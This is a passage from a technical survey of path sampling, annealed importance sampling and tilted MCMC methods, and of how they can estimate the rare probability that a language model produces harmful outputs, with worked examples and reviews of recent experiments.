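One Markov chain can cover the whole path by moving in θ and β together. But if it samples from the unadjusted f_β(θ), the time it spends near each β is proportional to Z(β). In the twenty-token example, the chain would spend about 127,000 times as long near λ = ln 9 as near λ = 0, leaving almost no draws for estimating the slope over much of the path.

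Dividing f_β(θ) by a function c(β), called a *pseudo-prior*, can even out the time the chain spends at each value of β. If c(β) were proportional to Z(β), the chain would spend equal time at every value. Since Z(β) is unknown, Gelman and Meng suggested starting from a guess and updating it as estimates come in. Yao, Cademartori and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Path Sampling in Metastable Posterior Distributions*, developed this suggestion into an automated procedure with a stopping rule.

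1. **Joint sampling.** The chain moves in θ and in an extra variable a, which runs from 0 to 2 and determines β. As a increases, β stays at 0 until a = 0.1, rises smoothly to 1 at a = 0.8, stays there until a = 1.2, and then returns to 0 in the same way. A full sweep of a is thus a round trip from base to target and back. The chain samples from a density proportional to f_β(θ)/c(β), with c = 1 at first.
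2. **Estimating log Z.** The algorithm sorts the draws by a, calculates the derivative of log f_β(θ) with respect to a for each draw, and integrates with the trapezoid rule. Most values of a have only one draw, so each slope is noisy, but the integral averages over thousands of them.
3. **Updating the pseudo-prior.** A least-squares regression fits a smooth curve to the estimated log Z. The fitted Z becomes the new c.
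4. **Checking and repeating.** The time that the chain spends near each a is proportional to Z/c, so it should be uniform if c is right. The algorithm estimates this density, takes its reciprocal at each draw, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest values. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy their tail is. The procedure stops when k̂ falls below 0.7, and otherwise returns to step 1.

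The estimate in step 2 uses the draws from all rounds. This is valid because c depends only on β. Changing c alters how often the chain visits each temperature but not the distribution of θ at that temperature. For the same reason, an inaccurate c makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

The adaptation adjusts only the time spent on each part of the path, while the base distribution and the form of the path stay fixed. By default, the algorithm aims for uniform time over the variable a instead of the variance-minimising density, because uniform time ensures that the chain moves all the way between base and target. The user can choose the variance-minimising density, but it depends on unknown quantities that need further adaptation.

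A small k̂ is evidence that the chain has visited every temperature, but it can't show whether the draws missed a separate peak, because a missed peak affects neither the slopes nor the estimated density of a.

Path sampling gives an unbiased estimate of log Z, apart from integration error, whereas annealed importance sampling does so for Z itself. Exponentiating the path sampling estimate therefore gives a value of Z that is too high on average. If the error in log Z is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, the average estimate of Z is 0.5% too high, but with a standard deviation of 1 it is 65% too high.

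### Tests on separated peaks and funnels

Yao and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a model with one unknown proportion, for which an exact formula gives log Z at every temperature. They compared it with three other tempering methods, two of which used eleven fixed temperatures. In the easy case, the base and target overlapped. All four methods eventually approached the true curve, and adaptive path sampling almost recovered it in the first round, using 3,000 draws. In the hard case, the base and target were two isolated spikes, and log Z changed very quickly near β = 0. Adaptive path sampling had nearly converged after eight rounds. The best of the other methods used fixed temperatures and came reasonably close at round 13, but it remained unstable. The other two were too noisy to be useful.

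Yao and colleagues next tested adaptive path sampling on distributions with several peaks. For two Gaussians in one dimension, the chain covered the whole path after four rounds. For ten well-separated Gaussians in 10 to 100 dimensions, they measured how far each peak's share of the draws was from the correct 10%. Adaptive path sampling had the smallest average error at every dimension, even though one competitor started from the true normalising constant. Its accuracy did not get worse with dimension, but Yao and colleagues attribute this to the mild growth of log Z in this problem.

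Another target was a two-dimensional, flower-shaped distribution with forty petals joined by narrow regions. The baseline was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard Markov chain method that uses gradients to make long moves. Over 15 repetitions, adaptive path sampling reached a standard threshold for good mixing in about a quarter of the baseline's time, including adaptation time.

In a funnel-shaped distribution, a narrow passage obstructs the sampler, rather than a region of low density between peaks. Raising the temperature does little to widen the passage, so the algorithm uses the parameter that is hard to sample as the position on the path. Path sampling can estimate this parameter's marginal density because, at each value, that density is the normalising constant for the distribution of the other parameters. The algorithm then uses the estimate to make the chain spend more time at values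 it has rarely visited.

The test case was a standard model of results from eight schools, in which a parameter τ measures how much the schools differ. When τ is near zero, the schools' effects must be almost equal, and an ordinary chain seldom enters this narrow neck of the funnel-shaped distribution. With 4,000 draws, adaptive path sampling estimated the lower quantiles of τ, for tail probabilities from 0.001 to 0.1, more accurately than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, even with a reparametrisation that removes the funnel. The advantage was greatest for the most extreme quantiles. Adaptive path sampling was also more accurate in the upper tail, except at the smallest quantile. It needed more computing time than a single ordinary run, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of draws favours it.

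This experiment comes closest to estimating a harm probability, because it concerns the tail of a distribution. But a tail probability of 0.001 is a thousand times larger than one in a million, and τ is a single continuous number, so the chain can use gradients to move along it.

### What the user still has to choose

The user still has to make several choices, although Yao and colleagues describe the method as needing little tuning. The most important is the base distribution, which must be easy to sample and reasonably close to the target. The method can work with a cruder base than importance sampling can, but Yao and colleagues don't offer an automatic way to construct one. The user also sets the number of draws per round and the functions used to smooth log Z, though the choice of functions made little difference in their tests.

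The starting value of c can matter as well. If Z(β) is many orders of magnitude smaller than Z(0) everywhere beyond the base, a chain that begins with c = 1 stays at the base. The slope there is zero by construction, so the updates have no information to use. In this case the authors start from a rough importance sampling estimate of log Z, which only has to be accurate enough for the chain to leave the base.

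They also report that the algorithm failed when they applied it to the text of *Pride and Prejudice* with latent Dirichlet allocation, a model that represents each passage as a mixture of topics. The model had thousands of parameters, and log Z was in the tens of thousands. After ten rounds of 3,000 iterations, the chain still covered only a narrow range of temperatures. A 1% error in a log Z of 10,000 is 100. An error that large at one temperature multiplies the time the chain spends there by about 10⁴³, so the chain is effectively stuck. The k̂ diagnostic detected the problem.

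For a harm probability, log Z would not be large enough to cause this failure by itself. The natural logarithm of one in a million is −13.8, and a 1% error in it changes the probability by about 15%. A path can still fail for other reasons. If the distribution changes abruptly at some critical temperature, as a material does when it freezes, chains on any geometric path can become too slow to be practical, and better placement of the draws won't help. Yao and colleagues suggest other kinds of path for such cases but leave them to future work.

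### Schedules from the barrier

Later work applies the same placement rule to annealed importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo. Syed and colleagues call the local standard deviation of U the *local barrier*, and their global barrier is its integral along the path. Under their idealised assumptions, with N runs of K small steps, the relative variance of the estimated Z cannot be lower than about

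(global barrier)² / (N K).

A schedule reaches this limit when every step covers an equal share of the barrier, so the steps are shortest where U varies most. In the twenty-token example, the global barrier is 4.15, and its square is the 17.2 in the earlier table. The best fine schedule for annealed importance sampling therefore has the same variance per draw as the best fixed grid for path sampling.

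The barrier is unknown at first, so Syed and colleagues estimate it in rounds. The first round goes from base to target in a single step. After each round, the algorithm calculates how much the weight ratios varied at each step, adds up the results to get a curve of accumulated barrier, and places the new values of β at evenly spaced heights on that curve. The next round uses more runs and more steps, for instance √2 times as many of each.

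This design keeps the estimate of Z unbiased because each round's schedule is fixed before the round begins. Earlier adaptive methods choose the next β during the run, usually to keep a version of the effective sample size constant. This makes their running time unpredictable, and stopping them early gives no usable estimate. The round-based method gives an estimate at the end of every round. Without resampling, it also keeps the low memory use of annealed importance sampling.

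On 12 statistical models, the accuracy for a given amount of computation was similar to that of parallel tempering, which runs chains at several temperatures side by side and swaps their states. Well-tuned parallel tempering was slightly better on some of the models. In tests on two models using graphics processors, the round-based version of annealed importance sampling was 10 to 100 times faster than an earlier adaptive method at the same variance. This was mainly because its runs exchange information only once per round, while the earlier method needs an exchange at every step.

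The theory assumes kernels that mix well, but in six test problems the estimated barrier changed little with much weaker kernels, as long as they moved the state at all. Other researchers now use the schedule as a strong baseline. For example, *Diffusion-based Annealed Boltzmann Generators* (2026) uses it in every experiment with tempering paths to give those methods their most favourable setting.

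## What changes when the target is a language model's harmful outputs?

The harm probability corresponds to the marginal likelihood in Bayesian inference, and the other parts of the two problems match up as well.

| Bayesian inference | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Prior | Tested model, p(y) |
| Likelihood of the data | Judge's verdict, 1[y in H] |
| Posterior | Tested model restricted to H |
| Marginal likelihood | Harm probability, p(H) |

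Work on engineering failures draws the same comparison, for instance *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) generalises it for text by multiplying a model's distribution by any non-negative function of the finished output, such as one that picks out harmful outputs.

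The tested model is a convenient prior because generating an output gives an exact, independent draw from p, and anyone who can run the model can also compute the probability of a given text. The difficulty comes from the judge, whose yes-or-no verdict replaces a likelihood that would usually vary gradually.

### Why ordinary tempering fails

The usual geometric path multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power β. With a yes/no judge, the likelihood is either 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so every distribution after β = 0 is already the target.

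In annealed importance sampling, the first update would multiply the weight by 1 if the initial draw is harmful and by 0 if it isn't. Every later ratio is 1, so the average weight is the fraction of initial draws that were harmful. The method therefore gives the same estimate as counting harmful draws, and the moves after the initial draw are wasted.

Path sampling does worse. At any β above 0, every draw is harmful, so the logarithm of the verdict is always 0. The integral is therefore 0, which gives an estimate of 1 for p(H). If the true probability of harm is one in a million, log Z falls by 13.8, but the entire fall is a jump at β = 0, where the identity does not hold.

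A judge that returns a probability of harm instead of a yes/no verdict would avoid the zeros, but it would change the quantity being estimated. If it gives ordinary refusals a probability of 0.001, the average over the tested model's outputs is about 0.001, which is a thousand times too high when p(H) is one in a million. A graded judgment can still guide the sampler, as long as the last step of the calculation uses the yes/no verdict.

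### Tilting by a graded score

The twenty-token example tilted the tested model by the number of bad tokens. Any score s(y) that tends to be higher for outputs closer to the harm event can take the place of that count, giving

f_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(λ s(y)),

with λ rising from 0 to some largest value Λ. In annealed importance sampling, the correction that undoes the tilt becomes the last weight ratio, 1[y in H] × exp(−Λ s(y)), and the average weight is then an unbiased estimate of p(H). *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses the same structure to evaluate autonomous systems.

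Tilting too strongly can overshoot the most likely harmful outputs. In the twenty-token example, setting λ to ln 9 raises the average number of bad tokens to ten, the threshold for harm, and doubling λ raises it to 18. Outputs with exactly ten bad tokens account for 90% of the probability of harm, but with the doubled λ they would appear only about six times in a million draws.

Capping the score at the threshold prevents this. If s(y) is the smaller of the count and ten, all harmful outputs get the same score and keep their relative probabilities. About 32% of draws are harmful at λ = ln 9 and 91% at twice that value. As λ grows further, the distribution approaches the ideal proposal. *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (2019) gets a similar result by replacing the yes/no step with a smooth S-shaped function of the score that gets steeper at each stage.

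The harder problem is finding a score that distinguishes between harmless outputs. Tilting by the verdict itself multiplies the odds of a harmful output by exp(λ) and, unlike tempering, produces a series of different distributions. However, a run that starts at a refusal gets no information about which changes lead towards H, so it still has to find a harmful output by chance. The judge that Angell and colleagues use has five grades, which would help only if the tested model produces the middle grades often enough for them to serve as intermediate steps.

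The ideal score for an unfinished output is the probability that it will end up harmful. Yang and colleagues point out that computing this probability requires summing over all possible continuations, and that before the first token it equals p(H), the quantity we want to estimate. Learning an approximation from ordinary outputs is also difficult, because only a fraction p(H) of them are harmful. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes important data through a combination of tool calls. This outcome is easy to define, but there may be no natural measure of how close the agent came to it.

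### Nested events

A score can also define a series of events, each contained in the one before. With levels γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K, let H_k be the set of outputs that score at least γ_k, and choose the last level so that H_K = H. The intermediate distributions are

f_k(y) = p(y) × 1[s(y) ≥ γ_k],

and the harm probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

p(H) = p(H₁) × p(H₂ | H₁) × … × p(H_K | H_{K−1}).

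If each level contributes a factor of 0.1, six levels give a probability of one in a million. *Bayesian Updating and Uncertainty Quantification using Sequential Tempered MCMC* (2018) describes this construction for engineering failures.

Annealed importance sampling without resampling is no more efficient than counting here. Each weight ratio is 1 if the run has reached the next level and 0 if it hasn't, so with perfect kernels only one run in a million keeps a non-zero weight through all six levels. Sequential Monte Carlo replaces the failed runs with copies of the successful ones at each level. With perfect kernels and N particles, the estimated fraction of runs that reach each next level has a relative variance of 9/N, and the product of the six fractions has a relative variance of about 54/N. A relative error of 10% therefore requires 5,400 particles, or 32,400 draws, compared with 100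 million for counting.

Path sampling doesn't apply to nested events, since the logarithm of an indicator has no useful derivative. With text, though, level methods can work on unfinished outputs. For example, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) move the sampling budget towards more promising prefixes and let the tested model continue them.

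### A path from an altered model

An altered model q that often produces harmful outputs allows a path that never leaves the harm event, so it needs no score. The intermediate distributions are

f_b(y) = q(y)^(1 − b) × p(y)^b × 1[y in H],

with b rising from 0 to 1. At b = 0, this is the altered model restricted to its harmful outputs, with normalising constant q(H). At b = 1, it is the tested model restricted to its harmful outputs, with normalising constant p(H). The derivative of log f_b(y) with respect to b is log [p(y)/q(y)], so the path sampling identity gives

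log p(H) − log q(H) = ∫₀¹ E_b[log (p(y)/q(y))] db.

Sampling from q and counting the harmful outputs gives an estimate of q(H), because harmful outputs are common under q. No published study appears to have used this path on a language model, so it is derived here directly from the general method. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, also describes annealed importance sampling as a bridge from an importance sampling proposal to its target.

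The annealed version works as follows.

1. Draw N outputs from the altered model and judge them. Give each harmless output a weight of 0.
2. Start a run from each harmful output, with a weight of 1.
3. At each step from b to b′, multiply the weight by (p(y)/q(y))^(b′ − b), then change the output with a kernel that leaves f_b′ unchanged. Omit the move after the last step.
4. Average the N final weights.

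With a single step from b = 0 to b = 1, each harmful output gets the weight p(y)/q(y) and stays as it was sampled. This is ordinary importance sampling from the altered model, the method that Angell et al. and Yang et al. use.

More steps can help when the altered model produces harmful outputs in the wrong proportions. Yang and colleagues separate the relative variance of importance sampling into two parts,

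(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is q(H) and D is the relative variance of the weights among harmful draws. The first part measures how scarce harmful outputs are under q, and the second how uneven their weights are.

In the earlier two-output example with poor coverage, the tested model produces A four times as often as B, while the altered model produces A about 2,500 times as often. Here r is 0.25, so scarcity contributes 3 to the bracket and uneven weights contribute 399. With 1,000 draws, the relative error is 63%. Along the path from q to p, B's share of the harmful outputs rises from 0.04% at b = 0 to 1% at b = 0.5 and 20% at b = 1. If the kernels were perfect, ten equal steps would reduce the contribution from uneven weights to 0.7 and the relative error to 6%. But perfect kernels would have to turn A into B without passing through a harmless output, because only harmful outputs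 have non-zero probability on this path.

The path also helps with long outputs but requires more computation. Suppose the log ratio at each token has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the tokens are independent. Over 200 tokens, the log weight has a variance of 8. If it is Gaussian, the effective sample size of a single step is 0.03% of the harmful draws. Eight steps with perfect kernels would raise this to 37%. An output of 800 tokens would need 32 steps to reach the same percentage, and each kernel move would also have to rewrite a longer text.

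The tilting path avoids this particular problem. Every intermediate distribution contains p(y), so p(y) cancels and leaves only the score in the weights. The weights therefore do not automatically become more uneven as outputs get longer.

### Mixing models token by token

The distribution f_b multiplies the probabilities of whole outputs and normalises once. A language model can't sample from it directly. It would be much easier to combine the two models at each token, sampling from

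r_b(u | h) = q(u | h)^(1 − b) × p(u | h)^b / z_b(h),

where u is the next token, h is the text so far including the prompt, and z_b(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying over all the tokens shows how this differs from the whole-output path:

q(y)^(1 − b) × p(y)^b = r_b(y) × z_b(h₁) × z_b(h₂) × … × z_b(h_T).

The factors z_b are smaller where the two models disagree more. They depend on the text, so leaving them out changes the relative probabilities of different outputs. They are easy to compute, though, and can be used as an importance weight to correct a sample drawn token by token.

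Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how much multiplying probabilities token by token can differ from multiplying the probabilities of whole outputs. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", so the product should favour people who are both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to generic endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They also compared each product with a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, and across 200 completions the correlation was 0.958 for the whole-output product and 0.090 for the token-by-token product.

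Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, come closest to the path from an altered model, but they combine models token by token. They start from two versions of a model, before and after fine-tuning that suppresses a failure. A parameter α is −1 at the fine-tuned version and 0 at the earlier one, and values above 0 extrapolate beyond the earlier version, where failures become more common. If P(α) is the failure rate, then

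d log P(α)/dα = the average of d log r_α(y)/dα over failures sampled at α,

where r_α is the combined model. For each output, the derivative is a sum over tokens that both models' next-token probabilities supply.

Integrating this slope would be path sampling on the token-by-token path. Sampling is exact at every α, so it needs no Markov chain, but near the fine-tuned model, collecting failures is as slow as plain counting. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore measure the failure rate and the slope at one value of α where failures are common, and extend a straight line in log P(α) down to the rare rates. In their introductory example, they estimated both from 1,024 outputs, of which 124 were failures. Of 41 estimates for short pieces of insecure code, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, and one of the other four was about eight times too low. Measurements at a single α can't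 confirm the straight-line assumption. The whole-output path uses kernel moves instead of this assumption.

### Moving from one text to another

The identities behind both methods and the proof of unbiasedness carry over to text unchanged. Finding a kernel that moves well is harder.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a gradient, but tokens are discrete, so there is no gradient between them. Several researchers have adapted gradient methods by representing tokens as points in a continuous space. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) finds that none of the earlier text samplers it examines is a valid Markov chain Monte Carlo method, so they would not sample from the intended distribution even if run forever. It proposes a valid alternative, as does *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023). The proof that the estimate is unbiased requires a valid sampler.

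A simpler kernel, *suffix resampling*, cuts the current output at a random position, keeps everything before the cut, and has the language model generate a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kernel from transition path sampling, a method for simulating rare molecular events. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses it to improve a model's reasoning.

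The acceptance rule follows from the requirement that moves from y to y′ balance moves from y′ to y. Let L and L′ be the lengths of the two outputs, counting the end-of-text marker, and let g be the model that writes the new ending. Choosing a particular cut has probability 1/L from y and 1/L′ from y′. For an unnormalised target f, the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

[f(y′)/f(y)] × [g(old ending | prefix)/g(new ending | prefix)] × (L/L′).

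On the tilting path, the tested model can write the ending, so g = p. The two outputs share a prefix, and the probabilities of the endings cancel. This leaves

exp(λ [s(y′) − s(y)]) × (L/L′).

With λ = 2, a new output of the same length that lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25 has a 61% chance of acceptance. If it is also twice as long, the chance is 30%. The length factor disappears if all outputs have the same fixed length, as in the experiments of Dorman and colleagues, or if the choice of cut doesn't depend on the current output, as in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026). For nested events, the sampler rejects any output below the current level and accepts any other with probability min(1, L/L′).

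On the path from an altered model, either model can write the ending. Let w(y) = p(y)/q(y). Any harmless y′ is rejected. For a harmful one, the ratio is

- (w(y′)/w(y))^b × (L/L′) if the altered model writes the ending, and
- (w(y)/w(y′))^(1 − b) × (L/L′) if the tested model writes it.

The choice affects coverage. In the two-output example, restarting from the beginning with the altered model proposes B only once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose A and B have the same length and share an opening, and that the tested model always completes this opening as one or the other. If the tested model writes the ending after that opening, it proposes B 20% of the time. A proposed move from A to B is then accepted with probability 4% at b = 0.5 and 53% at b = 0.9. If A and B had no opening in common, the tested model would have to produce B from scratch, which it does twice in ten million attempts.

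Similar problems can arise on the other paths. Regenerating the text after a late cut changes little, while regenerating it after an early cut discards the part that made the answer harmful, and the tested model may well write a refusal instead. Karan and Du warn that the time such a chain needs can grow exponentially in bad cases and that long sequences make this worse. They build the output in blocks, running the chain on a short text before extending it.

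*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) also applies suffix resampling with a yes/no condition, in this case whether the output follows a formal grammar. Its chain starts from an output constructed to satisfy the grammar. No comparable rule guarantees a harmful answer, so a chain restricted to H must get its starting point from an altered model or a bridge.

Kernel steps also take a lot of compute. A uniformly random cut regenerates half the output on average, and every new output must be scored or judged. An annealed run with 100 intermediate distributions and one move at each generates about as many tokens as 50 complete outputs and needs about 100 calls to the judge. Neal's advice to use many distributions with few moves at each still applies, but the same amount of compute allows far fewer steps than it does in a small Bayesian model.

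### Decoding settings and model access

The sampling settings, which are part of the tested model's definition, can change p(H) a great deal. Suppose a harmful answer requires five choices, and at each one the model gives the necessary token a probability of 0.1 and the only alternative 0.9. At temperature 1, the probability of making all five choices is 10⁻⁵. At temperature 0.7, the probability of each necessary token falls to 0.042, and the probability of all five is about 80 times smaller. At temperature 0, the model always produces the same output, so p(H) is either 0 or 1.

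The calculation of p(y) must use the same settings. Karan and Du prove that sampling each token at a low temperature differs from raising the probability of the whole output to a power, though people often treat the two as equivalent. In an example adapted from theirs, the possible outputs are ab, with probability 0.44, and ba and bb, with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the whole-output probabilities and renormalising gives a 55% chance of starting with a, while doing the same to the first-token probabilities gives 38%. A deployed model at temperature 0.5 squares and renormalises the probabilities one token at a time, so an importance weight based on squared whole-output probabilities would be wrong.

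At each position, many systems also apply top-p truncation, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability such as 0.95 and rescales their probabilities. Any output that includes a discarded token has zero probability, so a harmful output that was merely rare can become impossible. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that rescaling at each position, instead of once over whole outputs, can produce a divergence that grows in proportion to the maximum length.

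Truncating the tested model makes importance sampling less efficient but keeps it unbiased. If 1% of the tokens sampled from the altered model are ones that truncation discards, only 13% of its 200-token outputs have a non-zero weight. Outputs that contain a discarded token would also make log (p/q) infinite on the path from the altered model, so both q(H) and the path must exclude them.

Truncating the altered model is riskier, because it may leave that model unable to produce some harmful outputs that the tested model can. The estimate would then be too low on average, and the error could not be detected from the sample. Angell and colleagues prevent this by averaging the altered model's next-token probabilities with the tested model's, so that every output the tested model can produce has a nonzero probability.

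Finally, the methods need different kinds of access to the tested model.

| Calculation | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Counting | Complete outputs |
| Tilting or nested events, with the tested model writing new endings | Outputs continued from a chosen prefix |
| Importance sampling, or a path from an altered model | The probability of any given text |
| Extrapolation as in Reichherzer and colleagues | All next-token probabilities from both models, which must share a tokenizer |

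Dorman and colleagues note that their method works through an ordinary interface, because the token probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. The interface must still let the user fix the beginning of the model's answer. Importance sampling needs more access, because the tested model has to assign a probability to text that the altered model wrote. An interface that reports probabilities only for tokens the tested model has just generated isn't enough. With a temperature other than 1 or with truncation, the calculation also needs the other tokens' probabilities to rescale correctly.

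Importance weights are also harder to compute when a model writes hidden reasoning before its answer. The probability of the visible answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. The weight can be computed only for the reasoning and answer together, so people outside the developer who see only the answer can't calculate it.

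## What happened when tilted and annealed sampling was tried on language models?

No study seems to have applied annealed importance sampling or adaptive path sampling to a language model's harmful outputs. Work on harmful outputs has used other methods; Angell and colleagues, for instance, reweight outputs from an altered model. Three experiments come closer to the two methods because they use a Markov chain to sample from tilted distributions, but none of them measures harm. Their rare events are children's stories that are unusually hard to read, outputs that contain a chosen token, and random prompts that make a chosen token the most probable next one.

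### A ladder of tilts on a small model

Dorman and colleagues studied TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Every output continued the same opening, about an animal in a forest, for 100 tokens at temperature 1. They used two scores, one at a time. The first was the log-probability that the model gives its own output. The second was the automated readability index, a standard measure of how hard a text is to read:

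4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A value of 1 suits a child of five or six and 14 suits a university student, so a high value is mild misbehaviour in a model meant for small children.

For each score, they tilted the model in both directions, using ten increasingly strong tilts each way. They ran ten chains per direction, and each chain took 40,000 suffix-resampling steps at each tilt, producing about 8 million outputs in total. Each step rewrote half the output on average, for a total of about 400 million tokens. For comparison, they generated 4.2 million ordinary outputs using the same number of tokens.

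Each chain started at the weakest tilt, and its last output at each tilt became its first output at the next. Dorman and colleagues call this annealing, but unlike the runs in annealed importance sampling, these chains collect no weights. Annealing only gives them a better starting point at each new tilt. Without weights to correct for a chain that lags, each chain has to run long enough at each tilt to settle.

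That is why the chains take so many steps at each tilt. Dorman and colleagues also discarded the first 10% of the steps and checked the rest with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. The statistic is close to 1 when the chains agree, and the researchers dropped any tilt where it reached 1.1.

They name two drawbacks of annealing. A chain has to visit the tilts in order, so the tilts can't be sampled in parallel. Samples from different tilts are also correlated, because they come from the same chain.

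These chains also provide the average score at each tilt, which is what path sampling needs, but Dorman and colleagues combined the samples with a different method.

### Pooling the samples with MBAR

The method is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which comes from computational chemistry. Suppose the chains produce N_k samples at tilt λ_k, and N samples in total. MBAR pools them all and ignores which tilt each one came from. The pool is then a sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions, and the importance weight that corrects an output y back to the tested model is

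W(y) = N / Σ_k [N_k exp(λ_k s(y)) / Z_k],

where Z_k is the normalising constant at tilt λ_k. As in the other weights on a tilting path, p(y) cancels. The average of W(y) × 1[y in H] over the pool estimates p(H).

The constants Z_k are unknown, but each is itself an average over the tested model, namely the average of exp(λ_k s(y)). The pool can therefore estimate them with the same weights:

Z_j = (1/N) Σ_n W(y_n) exp(λ_j s(y_n)).

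There is one equation for each tilt, and every Z also appears on the right-hand side, inside W. One can solve the equations by guessing each Z, calculating the right-hand sides, using the results as the next guess, and repeating until the values stop changing. The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor. The tested model is the distribution with λ = 0, and its constant is 1, which fixes that factor. Dorman and colleagues added 200,000 ordinary outputs to the pool.

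In the twenty-token example, suppose half the pool comes from the tested model and half from the tilt λ = ln 9. An output with two bad tokens has a weight of almost exactly 2, since nearly all such outputs come from the untilted half. Any particular output with ten bad tokens is about 27,000 times as likely under the tilt as under the tested model, so its weight is 7.3 × 10⁻⁵.

MBAR has no integration error, and each sample helps to estimate every constant. However, neighbouring tilted distributions must overlap, because the samples can't determine the ratio of two constants if no output is plausible under both tilts. Dorman and colleagues checked the overlap and found it sufficient. MBAR also assumes that each chain has settled into its tilted distribution, so it can't correct for a chain that has missed part of that distribution.

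### How far the estimates reached

In a July 2026 conference talk, Dorman and colleagues reported estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, which they described as a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. This factor compares the number of samples they used with the 10¹⁴ that direct sampling would need to produce one such output on average. The main experiment in their paper used about 8 million outputs, which would make the factor closer to 10⁷. Neither factor measures accuracy, because nobody has an independent value for probabilities that small.

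The error bars come from resampling the chains at random 100 times and recalculating the estimate each time. In the tails, these 96% intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than the intervals from counting. But resampling can only reuse outputs that some chain produced, so the intervals don't include the error from outputs that every chain missed.

A second check compared estimates from the full chains with estimates from only the first half of each chain. Most estimates changed little, but a few in the far tails changed by nearly their whole value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude, and that longer chains would improve them more than extra chains would.

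Chains strongly tilted towards a high readability index also often got stuck in repetitive text, such as a story about a friend called "Trurururu" in which the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. One enormous nonsense word raises the index by increasing the number of characters per word, without making the writing more sophisticated. Almost any new ending then lowers the score, so the chain rejects it. Dorman and colleagues suggest parallel tempering, in which swapping outputs with weakly tilted chains would free a stuck chain, but they did not test it.

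The same thing could happen with a score for harm. For safety work, they suggest a score such as the number of words that hint at unsafe content. With that score, a strongly tilted chain could settle on an output that repeats one alarming word, and a judge would label that output harmless.

Dorman and colleagues also tried four other prompts with the same tilts and half as many steps. The tilted samples reached further into the tails than counting in nearly every case, but for one prompt they did worse in the lower tail. Tilts that suit one prompt may therefore need adjusting for another. The researchers list a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

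### A test against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tried this method on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. Each event was the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small. To get a reference value, they generated about a million ordinary outputs and, for each one, added up the probabilities the model gave the chosen token at every position until it appeared. The average of these sums equals the probability of the event, and an output contributes to it even if the token never appears.

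The score was the log-probability of the chosen token, averaged over the ten positions. Ten chains went through tilts from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Together with some ordinary outputs, they produced 128,000 samples per event.

| Chosen token | Reference probability | Share of samples with the token | Estimate from tilted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
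| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The method worked for the first two tokens but never produced the other three. Yang and colleagues' own method, which samples from an altered model, came within a factor of 1.6 of all five reference values. They also warn that chains can miss an event completely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin check, because chains that all miss it give similar results.

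Their explanation is that the chain makes local edits, which rarely reach isolated modes (small groups of outputs cut off from the rest). Suppose "iminary" appears only after "prel", and "prel" is almost always followed by "iminary". Being one edit away from "prel" doesn't raise an ordinary output's score. The score rises only after the tested model writes "prel" by chance, which is about as rare as the event itself.

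Dorman and colleagues point out that early tokens are especially hard to change. In a long output, the chain rarely cuts that early, and when it does, it usually rejects the new text because the score is low.

Isolated modes may not be the whole explanation, though. For the rarest GPT-2 token that Yang and colleagues report, in outputs of 50 tokens, a million ordinary outputs gave a reference value with a relative standard error of only 0.74%. Such a small error suggests that the probability is spread over many ordinary texts that could continue with the token but almost never do. If the five tokens in the table behave similarly, the tilt can favour texts that make the token somewhat more likely, but the tested model still has to draw it. Drawing the token also adds little to the score, because the score measures how probable the token was at each position, not whether it appeared.

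### Was the comparison fair?

In some respects the test favored the tilted method. The score was closely related to the event, and Yang and colleagues allowed the tilted method 1.38 times as much computation as their own, including training. Their tilts were also stronger than Dorman and colleagues' rule of thumb recommends. Under that rule, the strongest tilt is about 0.1 when scores are of order 10, as the log-probabilities of such rare tokens are.

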